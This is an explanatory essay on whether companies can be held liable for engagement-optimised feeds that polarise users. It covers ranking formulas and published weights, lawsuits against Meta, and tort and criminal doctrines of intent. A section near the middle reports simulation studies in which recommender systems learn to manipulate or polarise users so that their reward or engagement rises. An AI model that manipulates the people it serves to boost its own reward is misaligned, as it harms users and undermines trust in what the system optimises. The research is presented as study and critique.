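# Proving intent to polarise: legal liability for AI systems that optimise for engagement

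## What a claim of intent to polarise has to establish

A claim of intent to polarise alleges that a company ran a system that made people more hostile to their political opponents, and that the company wanted this or knew it would happen. Claimants usually target social media feeds, but now make the same complaint about chatbots trained on users' approval. They usually allege that the company set the system to hold people's attention and knew that hostility holds attention well, not that anyone designed the system to produce hostility. Most of the litigation is American, so most of the rules come from American law.

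### Recommender systems and engagement

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video or the songs in a suggested playlist. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that most large systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The system scores each candidate for the user and fills the feed with the highest-scoring items, often after a final step that stops one topic or source from crowding out the rest.

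The ranking score mainly reflects a prediction of whether the user will click on, comment on, share or keep watching the item. These actions are called engagement, and a system's engagement objective is the combination of them that its designers have set it to maximise. Stray and colleagues point out that teams of employees select the objectives and judge the results. This matters in court because the state of mind at issue belongs to a company and its staff.

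Platforms optimise for engagement because they sell advertising space between posts, and a user who stays longer sees more ads. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, about 98%, came from advertising. It showed 12% more ads than the year before at an average price 9% higher, which together account for the whole 22% growth in its advertising revenue. Meta lists a failure to keep up "engagement levels" among the risks to its business.

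But the link between ranking and revenue is indirect. Even at services funded by advertising, one system often ranks the posts and another picks the ads, each with its own objective. Engagement ranking brings in time and return visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have kept some of their users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to go on using it, and the gap lasted for months or years. These experiments don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the ordinary feeds also weighed many other signals and the chronological ones still filtered for quality. The results do explain why a company would be slow to give engagement up, and they supply the innocent explanation a defendant will offer, that the company wanted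 people to stay.

### Polarisation and the feeling thermometer

Polarisation has several meanings, and a complaint that does not specify which one it means is hard to prove or rebut. One meaning is issue polarisation, a growing distance between groups' positions on policy. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts that research began with this kind. Scholars still dispute how much of it there is among voters. Some read the American survey data as evidence that voters have become more extreme, while others think the same data show that voters have only moved to the party that fits the beliefs they already held.

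Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people who support the opposing political side. A voter with moderate views on tax can still be unhappy at the thought of their child marrying someone from the other party. Critics of engagement ranking mostly have this kind of polarisation in mind, but according to *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, two-thirds of studies of it do not define what they are measuring.

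Stray and colleagues distinguish polarisation, a hardening of divisions across a population, from radicalisation, in which a small number of individuals break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence. A feed could make millions of people feel slightly colder towards the other party without producing an attacker, or help to produce an attacker without changing average attitudes. The injuries people sue over tend to be caused by attackers, while most research on feeds concerns average attitudes.

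A claim of intent to polarise has to be about more than disagreement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a six-month experiment on social media feeds, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) treat conflict as a basic feature of democracy that need not do harm. In their view, it becomes a problem when it turns into strong loyalty to one's own side and hostility to the other.

Researchers usually measure that hostility with the feeling thermometer, a question that the American National Election Study, an academic survey, has asked for decades. Respondents rate a group from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 means that they feel warmly towards the group, below 50 that they don't much care for it, and 50 itself means neither. Researchers usually subtract a person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own, and follow the gap over time. Someone who gives 70 to their own party and 30 to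 the other has a gap of 40.

In live interviews, the average rating of the opposing party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). Part of the earlier fall may come from a change in the question's wording. Up to 1982 the survey asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and afterwards about the two parties, which people tend to rate lower than their ordinary supporters. The scale also measures only coolness, so a rating of 26 is not evidence of hatred, let alone of a readiness to hurt anyone.

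In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, new ranking rules narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points, while the American gap has widened by roughly 0.6 points a year over four decades. Effects measured in studies of feeds tend to be a point or two out of 100, averaged over thousands of people.

### A company that wanted only attention

The central difficulty in these claims is clearest in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The plaintiffs were Rohingya, members of a largely Muslim minority in Myanmar, who had fled their homes after attacks by soldiers and civilians. They alleged that Facebook promoted "toxic posts" because users were more likely to interact with them, and that Meta adjusted its algorithms to boost negative content so that people would stay longer and see more advertising.

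The judges illustrated the theory with two posts by one imaginary user, a recipe for a fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The conspiracy story draws angry comments and shares, so the system shows it to more people, and it draws still more comments and shares. Encouraged by the response, the user writes more such stories instead of recipes.

The Ninth Circuit noted that the plaintiffs did not allege that the algorithm boosted posts because of any preference Meta had about their content. On their theory, it would have promoted recipes just as hard if recipes had held people's attention as well. Meta can therefore answer that it pursued engagement and was indifferent to the subject. Claimants can reply that hostility was the predictable result, which the company foresaw and accepted. Or they can make the bolder reply that hostility was the means of gaining engagement,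 because the posts held attention by making people angry. Which reply a claimant can prove matters because courts distinguish between wanting a result, knowing that it is practically certain and knowingly running the risk of it.

### The parts of a civil claim

A person who sues for damages must prove every part of the claim, normally by showing that each is more likely than not to be true, so the defendant needs to defeat only one. The details vary by state and kind of claim, but the parts are roughly as follows.

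1. A duty: the defendant owed the claimant a legal obligation, for example to take reasonable care, to sell a product free of unreasonable dangers, or to obey a particular statute.
2. A wrongful state of mind, or a defect: the company acted intentionally, recklessly or carelessly, or else the product itself was defective, in which case strict liability can make the company's state of mind irrelevant.
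3. Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and it followed from that conduct in a natural and foreseeable way.
4. A compensable injury: the claimant suffered a kind of loss for which a court can award money.
5. No immunity: strictly a matter for the defence, this covers the constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, the 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post.

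A case can fail on more than one of these, as *M.P. v. Meta* did. In 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of one victim, the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, later sued Meta. According to *Algorithmic Armor* (Walker, 2026), a law review article critical of the outcome, she alleged that Meta had optimised Facebook for engagement, that its internal research showed divisive content drew the most engagement, and that the system repeatedly exposed Roof to extremist material and recommended white supremacist groups to him.

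In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held Meta immune under Section 230 and added that the claim would have failed on causation anyway. South Carolina law requires the injury to be "a natural and probable consequence" of what the defendant did, and the complaint did not specify how long Roof had belonged to extremist groups, how much time he spent on Facebook or how either was connected to the attack. Walker objects that the daughter had no means of finding out, because a case dismissed at the outset on immunity grounds never reaches discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. This is a good objection regarding what the system showed Roof, which only Meta could know. It is weaker regarding what Roof would have done without Facebook, since the complaint itself traced his radicalisation to a Google search in 2012 that led him to a white nationalist website.

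The Rohingya case also ended early, on Section 230 grounds. At that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' plausible allegations as true, so neither ruling is a finding on whether Facebook's feed spread hatred. Blaming the algorithm does not by itself avoid the immunity. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in November 2026, a trafficking victim pointed to the recommendations that put traffickers in touch with vulnerable users. The court still treated this as a claim about what users had posted and held that Section 230 barred it, although it sent another part of the case back to the trial court.

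### Why polarisation alone is not a compensable injury

American tort law would not compensate a claimant for becoming ten points colder towards the other party, even if the claimant could prove that Meta owed a duty, that it knew what its feed was doing, and that the feed caused the change. Courts award damages for bodily injury, damage to property, lost money and, within limits, serious emotional harm, but not for a lower opinion of one's political opponents. People who hold such an opinion seldom regard it as a loss. Their opponents have no general right to be liked, and defamation law protects them against false statements of fact, not dislike. Federal courts also require an injury that is concrete and particular to the plaintiff, which rules out a suit over a decline in public life that everyone shares.

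The doctrine also has a basis in principle. The American parties have moved apart in what they offer voters, and Good Authority argues that colder feelings towards the other side are partly a sensible response to that. A court that awarded damages for such feelings would have to decide how much dislike of a political party is too much.

Plaintiffs in actual cases have therefore sued over other injuries. The Rohingya plaintiffs sued over violence and displacement, claiming negligence and strict product liability and asking for at least $150 billion. Pinckney's daughter sued over a killing. The states that sued Meta in 2023 relied on harm to young people's mental health and on breach of statute. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, they accused the company of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding this from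 the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta settled the claims of 47 states in August 2026, in the second week of the trial, so no jury decided whether the design was deliberate.

A claimant whose real grievance is polarisation but who sues over violence instead must still prove polarisation as a step in causation, by showing that the feed raised hostility and that the hostility then moved particular people to attack. If the claim is over a teenager's depression or the unlawful collection of data, political hostility is no longer part of the case, so even a very large settlement is weak evidence that a company can be held liable for causing it.

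How much of this a claimant has to prove depends partly on who sues. Victims of violence and their families seek damages and have to prove all of it. Users sue over harm to themselves. In one large group of cases against Meta, individual users sue alongside school districts and state attorneys general, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), a notice from EPIC, a digital rights group that supported the plaintiffs. The attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce consumer protection statutes, under which they can often seek penalties and changes to the product without tracing any one person's injury to the feed. Regulators such as the European Commission apply their own statutes and impose fines instead of awarding damages. Public enforcement is the more promising route for a harm spread as thinly as polarisation,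 provided that some statute covers it.

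## How an engagement objective comes to favour divisive content

A feed that maximises engagement could make its users more hostile in three ways. It could rank divisive posts higher, reward people for writing more of them, or change users' tastes so that they come to like divisive posts. The evidence is strongest for ranking, because some of the numbers companies used to rank posts have become public. It is weakest for changes in taste, which researchers have mostly studied with simulated users.

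### How a feed scores a post

Outsiders know more about ranking on X, formerly Twitter, than on any other platform, because X has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed to the components that produce it. When a user opens the For You feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 other sources, many of which infer the user's interests from past behaviour. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old.

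A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying or reposting, on each remaining post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. By default, the code then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a post that meets both conditions keeps about 56% of its score. The system then orders the posts by score and inserts advertisements and account suggestions at fixed positions.

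The ranking score, before adjustments, is a weighted sum:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities in this product from the weights. The probabilities are forecasts that the model learns to make from users' past behaviour. The weights are the company's judgement of how much each reaction is worth to it, and it can easily change them.

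Suppose a user's feed could include a recipe and an attack on a political party. The user is more likely to like the recipe but more likely to comment on the attack.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, counting likes only | Score, like = 1 and comment = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| Partisan attack | 4% | 3% | 0.04 | 0.49 |

If only likes count, the recipe scores 0.10 and the attack 0.04, so the recipe goes first. If a comment counts for 15 likes, the recipe scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.005 = 0.175 and the attack scores 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49, so the attack goes first. With these probabilities, the order changes once a comment is worth more than 2.4 likes. The choice of weights produced this result, and whoever chose them could have done so without seeing either post or thinking about politics. The score also does not depend on what the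 comments contain. Under the attack, a comment of "well said" and a string of abuse add the same amount to its score.

### Facebook's weights of 2018

The best-known real case is Facebook's change to its News Feed in January 2018, which the company described as favouring "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected it to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. In 2021 Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal published the internal point system from leaked documents, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how close the two people were. At 30 points a comment, the invented attack above would score 0.94 and the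 recipe 0.25.

*Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) reports that the leaked documents also describe more confrontational exchanges and more misinformation after the change. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the new weights from those of everything else that happened in 2018, so the documents are better evidence of what people at Facebook believed than of what the weights did.

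The 2018 weights are out of date. Merrill and Oremus of the Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had lowered the value of the angry reaction in steps, from five likes in 2017 to zero in September 2020. In 2021 the company said it was putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. In January 2025 Meta partly reversed this, saying it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow more like any other post. It does not appear to have published its current weights. Its prediction methods are also changing. Zuckerberg told investors on the fourth-quarter 2025 results call that Meta was merging large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with its recommender systems.

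### X's published weights, 2023 to 2026

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023, with a readme file that gave the weights. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. A reply was worth 27 likes or 13.5 reposts. Two widely read accounts, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, wrongly equate a reply with 27 reposts. The file also gave large negative weights, −74 for a predicted request to see less of something (or a block or mute) and −369 for a report. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted how heavily negative feedback counted and that X had already revised the file once.

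Some of the 2023 rules favoured particular speakers. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. By the 2025 release, those boosts had been removed or were in code that no longer ran, although the model still took subscriber status as an input. The 2025 code listed 30 ranking weights but set them all to zero by default, with the real values supplied when the system runs, so readers could see which actions X predicted but not which it rewarded.

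X replaced that code on 20 January 2026 with a system built on a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots, adapted from its sister company's Grok model. X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*), which leaves the model to predict what users are likely to do from their past behaviour. The final score is still a weighted combination of predicted actions, according to the documentation in xAI's *X algorithm*. Engadget reported that X at first withheld the values of the weights "for security reasons". X published working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

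Li and Gao give the August weight for a reply as 5.0, down from 13.5. The most recent values come from a weaker source, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude and posts advice on gaining a larger audience.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 (late in the year) |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 (August) |
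| "Not interested" | −74, together with blocks and mutes | −55.72 (late in the year) |
| Report | −369 | −234 (late in the year) |

If the reply weight has stayed at 5.0, a reply now counts as much as about seven likes, and the attack in the example still outscores the recipe, by roughly 0.18 to 0.10. "Not interested" has a weight of −55.72, so raising the chance that the user will press it by 0.15 percentage points would erase that lead. But the system predicts each user's reactions separately and can show the attack to people who share its politics and are unlikely to object, and for them the penalty hardly matters.

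X's code is also relevant to the defence that a ranking system is indifferent to content. In the 2025 version, Bekavac and Mayer found an optional layer in which Grok labels each post with a political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics. No filter, weight or model input in the release uses it. The published code therefore fits the claim of indifference, but it can also log how many left- and right-leaning posts each viewer was shown, and an outsider cannot tell what X does with those counts. According to Mick, the late-2026 code includes a 70% cut, named "negativity", for strangers' posts with an unusually high ratio of reposts to likes, but X has left it switched off.

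These numbers should be treated with some caution as evidence, because X can change the weights from month to month and use different ones for different groups of users. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code that runs. Someone suing over a feed from 2021 would need that year's settings, which only the company holds.

### Why hostile posts score well

The formula favours divisive posts only if people react to them more, or react in the ways that carry the most weight. The usual explanation for such reactions is negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news and hostile remarks than to pleasant ones. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that a model can learn that anger holds attention without anyone telling it to favour anger.

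Chavalarias and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on French political Twitter. They estimated from real tweets how opinions spread and how much more likely people were to stop at a negative message. Simulated users read a feed, shared posts according to how closely they agreed with them, and stopped following accounts they disagreed with too often. The researchers compared a chronological feed with three feeds that ranked posts by the predicted chance of a share. One feed based its predictions on the tone of posts, one on their popularity, and one on both.

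In the simulation, ranking for engagement exposed users to as much as 300% more negative content and split opinion into more separate camps. The paper's conclusion that such systems "necessarily" have these effects is too strong, because the result follows from the model's assumptions and the simulated feed had neither moderation nor anything like X's penalty for "not interested". The paper does establish that a slight preference among users is enough to produce these effects, since the ranker learned to exploit one without being instructed to look for it.

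In a simulation, Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, calibrated it on 40 million tweets from the 2024 American election, and compared how far posts linking to unreliable websites and posts linking to mainstream news spread. Halving the weight on replies did not narrow the gap between them. The gap narrowed when they changed the form of the formula, so that likes and reposts could lift a post fully only if the model also predicted enough replies and quote posts. They attribute the problem to adding up the scores for each kind of reaction, which lets many quick reactions make up for a lack of considered ones.

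This is in tension with the example of the recipe and the attack, where the comments caused the problem. Li and Gao class replies as the thoughtful reaction, and their data partly support this. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for unreliable sources and 46% for mainstream ones. But they were studying misinformation. A false headline may spread through quick reposts while an insult to the other party draws furious replies, so the same weights could limit the headline's reach and promote the insult. To show that a heavy weight on comments rewarded hostility, a claimant would need evidence of what people wrote under political posts on the platform.

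A claim that a ranking system favours divisive posts also needs a baseline, such as a chronological feed, an earlier version of the ranking or a better design that the company could have used. In Li and Gao's data, tweets linking to unreliable sources got on average only a third as many views as those linking to mainstream news. Li and Gao object that the gap would have been wider under a different formula.

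### Rewards for people who write divisive posts

People who post to a ranked feed notice which of their posts do well. The Ninth Circuit's imaginary user, who turned from recipes to conspiracy stories, learned this by trial and error. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern on Twitter, where users whose outraged posts drew more likes and shares went on to express more outrage.

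Professionals respond more deliberately. Chavalarias and colleagues quote the leaked Facebook documents on political parties and journalists who felt forced to "skew negative in their communications on Facebook" after the 2018 change. On X, people who want an audience can look up what the algorithm rewards. Mick's post ends with a list of what earns points and how many, and Bekavac and Mayer mention a genre of such guides. Critics of platforms had asked for the weights to be published, but publishing them also helps people write posts that score well.

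Companies know that users write posts to raise their ranking scores. Mick reports that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. According to X, predicted replies to a post with the reply label no longer count towards its ranking. One switch is missing from the public code, so it isn't certain that the rule is active. Even if it is, it targets posts that ask for replies, so an attack on the other party that draws a thousand angry replies without asking for them may well escape it.

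The effect on authors also matters for causation. If the ranking changes what people write, a company can't answer a claim simply by showing that its feed reflects the posts available, because its past rankings helped determine what was posted. But authors make their own choices, so a defendant can blame them for any harm that depends on what they wrote.

Ranking also affects which users become influential. In the simulation by Chavalarias and colleagues, the most toxic users were more than twice as common among the most influential 1% as in the whole population. Users in that model gain influence when others share their posts, and the ranker showed people what they were likely to share.

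### Changing users so that they are easier to predict

A system scored on how well it predicts people's behaviour can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making people more predictable. A committed partisan's clicks are easier to predict than those of someone with mixed political views, because the partisan will reliably click on one side's posts. A recommender therefore scores higher if a user with mixed views becomes a partisan.

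A simple model, which Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, trace to Rossi and colleagues, shows how the loop works. Place a user's opinion x on a line from −1 to +1, and an article's position p on the same line. One version of the rule for clicks, which Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, set out, is:

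chance of a click = ½ + ½ × x × p

In the model used by Rossi and colleagues, a user who leans slightly one way (x = 0.2) clicks on a neutral article 50% of the time, on an article that matches their own view 52% of the time, and on the most extreme article on their side 60% of the time. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore offers the extreme article. If reading it moves the user to x = 0.4, the chance of a click on the next extreme article rises to 70%. They found that this process made opinions steadily more extreme and engagement steadily higher. This result follows largely from the model's assumption that users are always more likely to click on extreme articles on their own side than on moderate ones.

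A recommender can drift towards extreme content by chasing the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system would come to pursue changes in its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives that its own outputs have caused. The paper simulates a recommender that learned only to predict the next click, with no reward for later ones. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several copies side by side and periodically replaced the weaker performers with copies of the stronger. With this loop, users' interests shifted faster. A copy that happened to make its users easier to predict scored better and was copied in turn, though its own training did not reward it for changing them.

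In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. The reward was engagement with political posts. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations then succeeded more often. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this tampering because the algorithm gave up some engagement at the start to get more afterwards. Using diagrams of cause and effect, they also argue that the standard remedies for systems that interfere with their own reward do not prevent this, since influencing the user is part of what a recommender does.

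In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of past behaviour to forecast how an unreleased recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders that pushed preferences outside a "safe" range, such as the changes that would have happened without the system's interference. In their simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement. The forecasting matters more to a court than the penalty. If the method works on real users, a company could estimate before release how its system would change their preferences, and would find it harder to call the result unforeseeable.

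These results all come from simulated users, whose minds change according to rules the researchers wrote. The models track interests or positions on an issue, so even a perfectly accurate model could show issue polarisation or radicalisation but not affective polarisation.

X's published formula also fits the tampering story poorly, because it adds up immediate reactions to one post and has no term for what the user will be like next month. Some recommenders do have longer horizons. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019) reports Google's test of a reinforcement learning recommender on YouTube. A company that compares versions of its feed for months and keeps the one that holds users best is also running something like the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues, with employees doing the selecting. It may be unknowingly choosing versions that change users. Showing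 that this has happened would take the company's own long-term experiments, with measurements of attitudes as well as activity.

More recent simulations suggest that engagement signals can either increase or reduce polarisation. Davidson and Ye modelled an endless video feed in which many users could like, dislike or ignore each item and watched for varying lengths of time. Initially neutral populations polarised easily, while those already polarised got no worse, which would make the effect hard to detect in a divided country. Polarisation fell when they added a boost for items that were popular with everyone, so popularity, itself an engagement signal, reduced the harm that personalised engagement signals caused.

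Chandrasekaran and colleagues include polarisation in their recommender's objective, which is to maximise clicks minus a penalty for user opinions far from the centre. The recommender estimates those opinions from clicks alone. In their tests it reduced polarisation considerably while engagement stayed high. The size of the penalty is one more weight that somebody has to choose, and a platform that adopted it would be openly deciding how far from the centre its users' opinions ought to be.

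## What the law counts as intent

An engagement formula can promote hostile posts without anyone at the company wanting hostility. The company may still have intended the hostility in the legal sense, which is wider than the everyday one. American tort law distinguishes four grades of fault, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, substantial certainty, conscious disregard (also called recklessness) and negligence. Purpose and substantial certainty both count as intent.

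The standard definitions come from the Restatements, which are summaries of the rules courts have developed, written by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts don't have to follow a Restatement, but many adopt its wording.

An invented case illustrates what each grade of intent requires. A firm with 100 million users ranks their feeds by an engagement objective. For six months it orders the feeds of a random group of users by other signals instead. At the end, the gap on the feeling thermometer is two points wider among those who kept the engagement feed, and they spend 5% more time on the service. The head of product reads these results and keeps the engagement objective. A year later a user attacks a canvasser for the other party, and the canvasser sues the firm.

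### Purpose and substantial certainty

Under section 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the casebook chapter *Intentional Harm* quotes, people intend a result if they desire it or believe that it is "substantially certain to result" from their actions. Section 1 of the Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm, reprinted by the free law textbook publisher CALI, keeps both tests but requires knowledge instead of belief in the second. A person intends a consequence by acting "with the purpose of producing that consequence" or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". Intent does not depend on motive, so a firm that set out to make people hostile in order to sell advertising would intend the hostility just as much as one that did it out of hatred for a political party.

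To prove purpose, the canvasser would need evidence that someone with authority wanted users to be hostile, either for its own sake or as a way of keeping them online. An email proposing to make people angrier so that they stay longer would be strong evidence. The test results are weak evidence of purpose, because a manager can read that a policy has a bad effect, regret it and keep the policy for other reasons. (Whether the choice of objective can itself show purpose depends on what an intention is, which philosophers dispute.)

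The classic illustration of substantial certainty is a 1955 case from Washington State, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm*. Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a lawn chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit on it, and she fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that the boy had not meant to hurt her. The state's supreme court sent the case back for a finding on whether he knew she would try to sit where the chair had been, because that knowledge would be enough for the intent that battery requires.

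By this standard the firm comes close to intending hostility. The head of product knew that the feed had widened the gap and had no reason to think the effect would stop. The firm could still dispute how certain the result was. A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty when the feeds had the same effect. That falls short of making the firm practically sure that the engagement feed will keep raising hostility next year, with a different mix of users and news. Repeated tests with the same result would bring it most of the way to being sure.

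But intent always relates to a particular consequence, and the canvasser is suing over an assault. Knowing that users will feel two points colder towards the other party is very different from knowing that one of them will hit somebody.

### The English rule

The leading English authority on foresight and intent is the House of Lords' *R v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to hurt the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

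The House of Lords, then the highest British court, substituted a conviction for manslaughter. Lord Steyn held that the judge had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". The right test came from an earlier case, *Nedrick*, in which a man had set fire to a house and killed a child. If the defendant did not aim to cause death or serious injury, a jury may find intent only if that result was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated this.

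English judges adopted the virtual certainty test after trying looser ones. In *Hyam* (1975), on facts very like those of *Nedrick*, the House of Lords upheld a murder conviction after the trial judge told the jury that foresight of a high probability was enough. The three judges in the majority gave three different reasons. Lord Steyn accepted that virtual certainty is a demanding standard. It may not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team, because the terrorist could not be practically sure of that death. The attack on the canvasser is similar in that it also depended on what another person later chose to do.

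Lawyers still disagree about what *Woollin* decided. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which makes such foresight a kind of intent, as it is in the Restatements. But the approved direction only permits a jury to "find" intent, and in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) the Court of Appeal treated the test as a rule of evidence. On that reading, a jury could be sure that a defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain and still decline to find intent. Lord Steyn also warned that intent need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law, so the case is only a loose guide to how a civil court would treat a technology company.

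### Conscious disregard and negligence

Under section 2 of the Restatement (Third), a person is reckless if they know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to others, and the burden of the precaution is so small compared with the risk that failing to take it shows indifference. The invented firm knew of a risk of hostility. The canvasser would need to show that the firm also knew of a risk of violence, for example through a memo from its security staff linking attacks to the most hostile groups on the service.

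The firm would then argue that the change costs too much. A feed that holds people's attention 5% less could lose a company of Meta's size almost $10 billion a year, if advertising revenue fell in proportion. The claimant's best answer is that the company's size also multiplies the harm. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh a certain loss of money against an uncertain amount of violence, but a claimant who can point to a cheap change, such as a lower weight on comments under political posts, is in a much better position.

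Negligence requires no particular state of mind. Section 282 of the Restatement (Second) defines it as conduct that falls below the legal standard for protecting others from "unreasonable risk of harm". The canvasser would have to persuade the court that the firm owed a duty to strangers whom its users might attack, and that a reasonable firm would have foreseen the danger. American courts are reluctant to recognise such a duty. The test results would help show that the danger was foreseeable.

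These rules give companies a reason not to run such tests, because a firm that never measures hostility can't be substantially certain that it is causing any. The doctrine of wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court set out in the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), partly remedies this. It treats defendants as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The doctrine might cover a manager who cancels a study after seeing alarming early results, but it would not cover one who never thought of running the study. A claimant could still argue that the failure to test was negligent.

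### Certainty that someone will be hurt

The canvasser could instead argue that, with 100 million users, the firm might be sure that somebody will turn violent, even if it doesn't know who.

Suppose that the engagement feed gives each user a one in ten million chance per year of committing an attack that the user would not otherwise have committed. The expected number of extra attacks is then ten a year. Treating users as independent, the chance of at least one is

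1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

A firm that knew these figures would be as sure of an attack as Brian Dailey could have been of the fall, so on a literal reading of section 1, it would intend the attack.

The Restatement (Third) rejects this reading in a comment on the section, which would limit substantial certainty to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of people in a limited area. In its examples, a developer can be confident that building a tower will injure some workers, a railway knows that it will hurt people over the years, and a knife manufacturer knows that some customers will cut themselves, but none of them intends the injuries.

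The drafters worry about what follows from a finding of intent. Bublick (2009) explains that, for physical harm, proof of intent is enough for a basic case of liability. The claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless, so a carmaker that built the safest cars in the world would be in the wrong over every fatal crash it could predict. Insurance policies also commonly exclude harm that the insured intended.

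In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997), a federal court in Maryland refused to stretch intent in this way. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, Robert Shaw was a non-smoker who developed lung cancer after regularly sharing an enclosed truck with a colleague who smoked the company's cigarettes. He sued the manufacturer for battery, the tort of intentional harmful or offensive contact. The court dismissed that claim. The company may have known that smoke from its cigarettes would reach some non-smokers, but it did not know that it would reach any particular one.

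Workplace cases more often satisfy the test. In *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery* (2002), an employer had tied up the safety guard on a rolling mill, endangering the few workers who used the machine, and lowered the guard only when government inspectors came. New Jersey's supreme court let a jury decide whether the employer was substantially certain that a worker would be hurt.

The main objection to the drafters' limit is that a victim's anonymity seems to have little to do with how badly the defendant behaved. A factory owner who empties poison into a city's water supply to save on disposal costs may not know who will die. It would be odd to say that the owner intended a death if the water supplied one house but not if it supplied a million people. On this view, the knife manufacturer is not liable because selling knives is reasonable, and a business that causes certain and unjustified harm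 should not be treated the same way.

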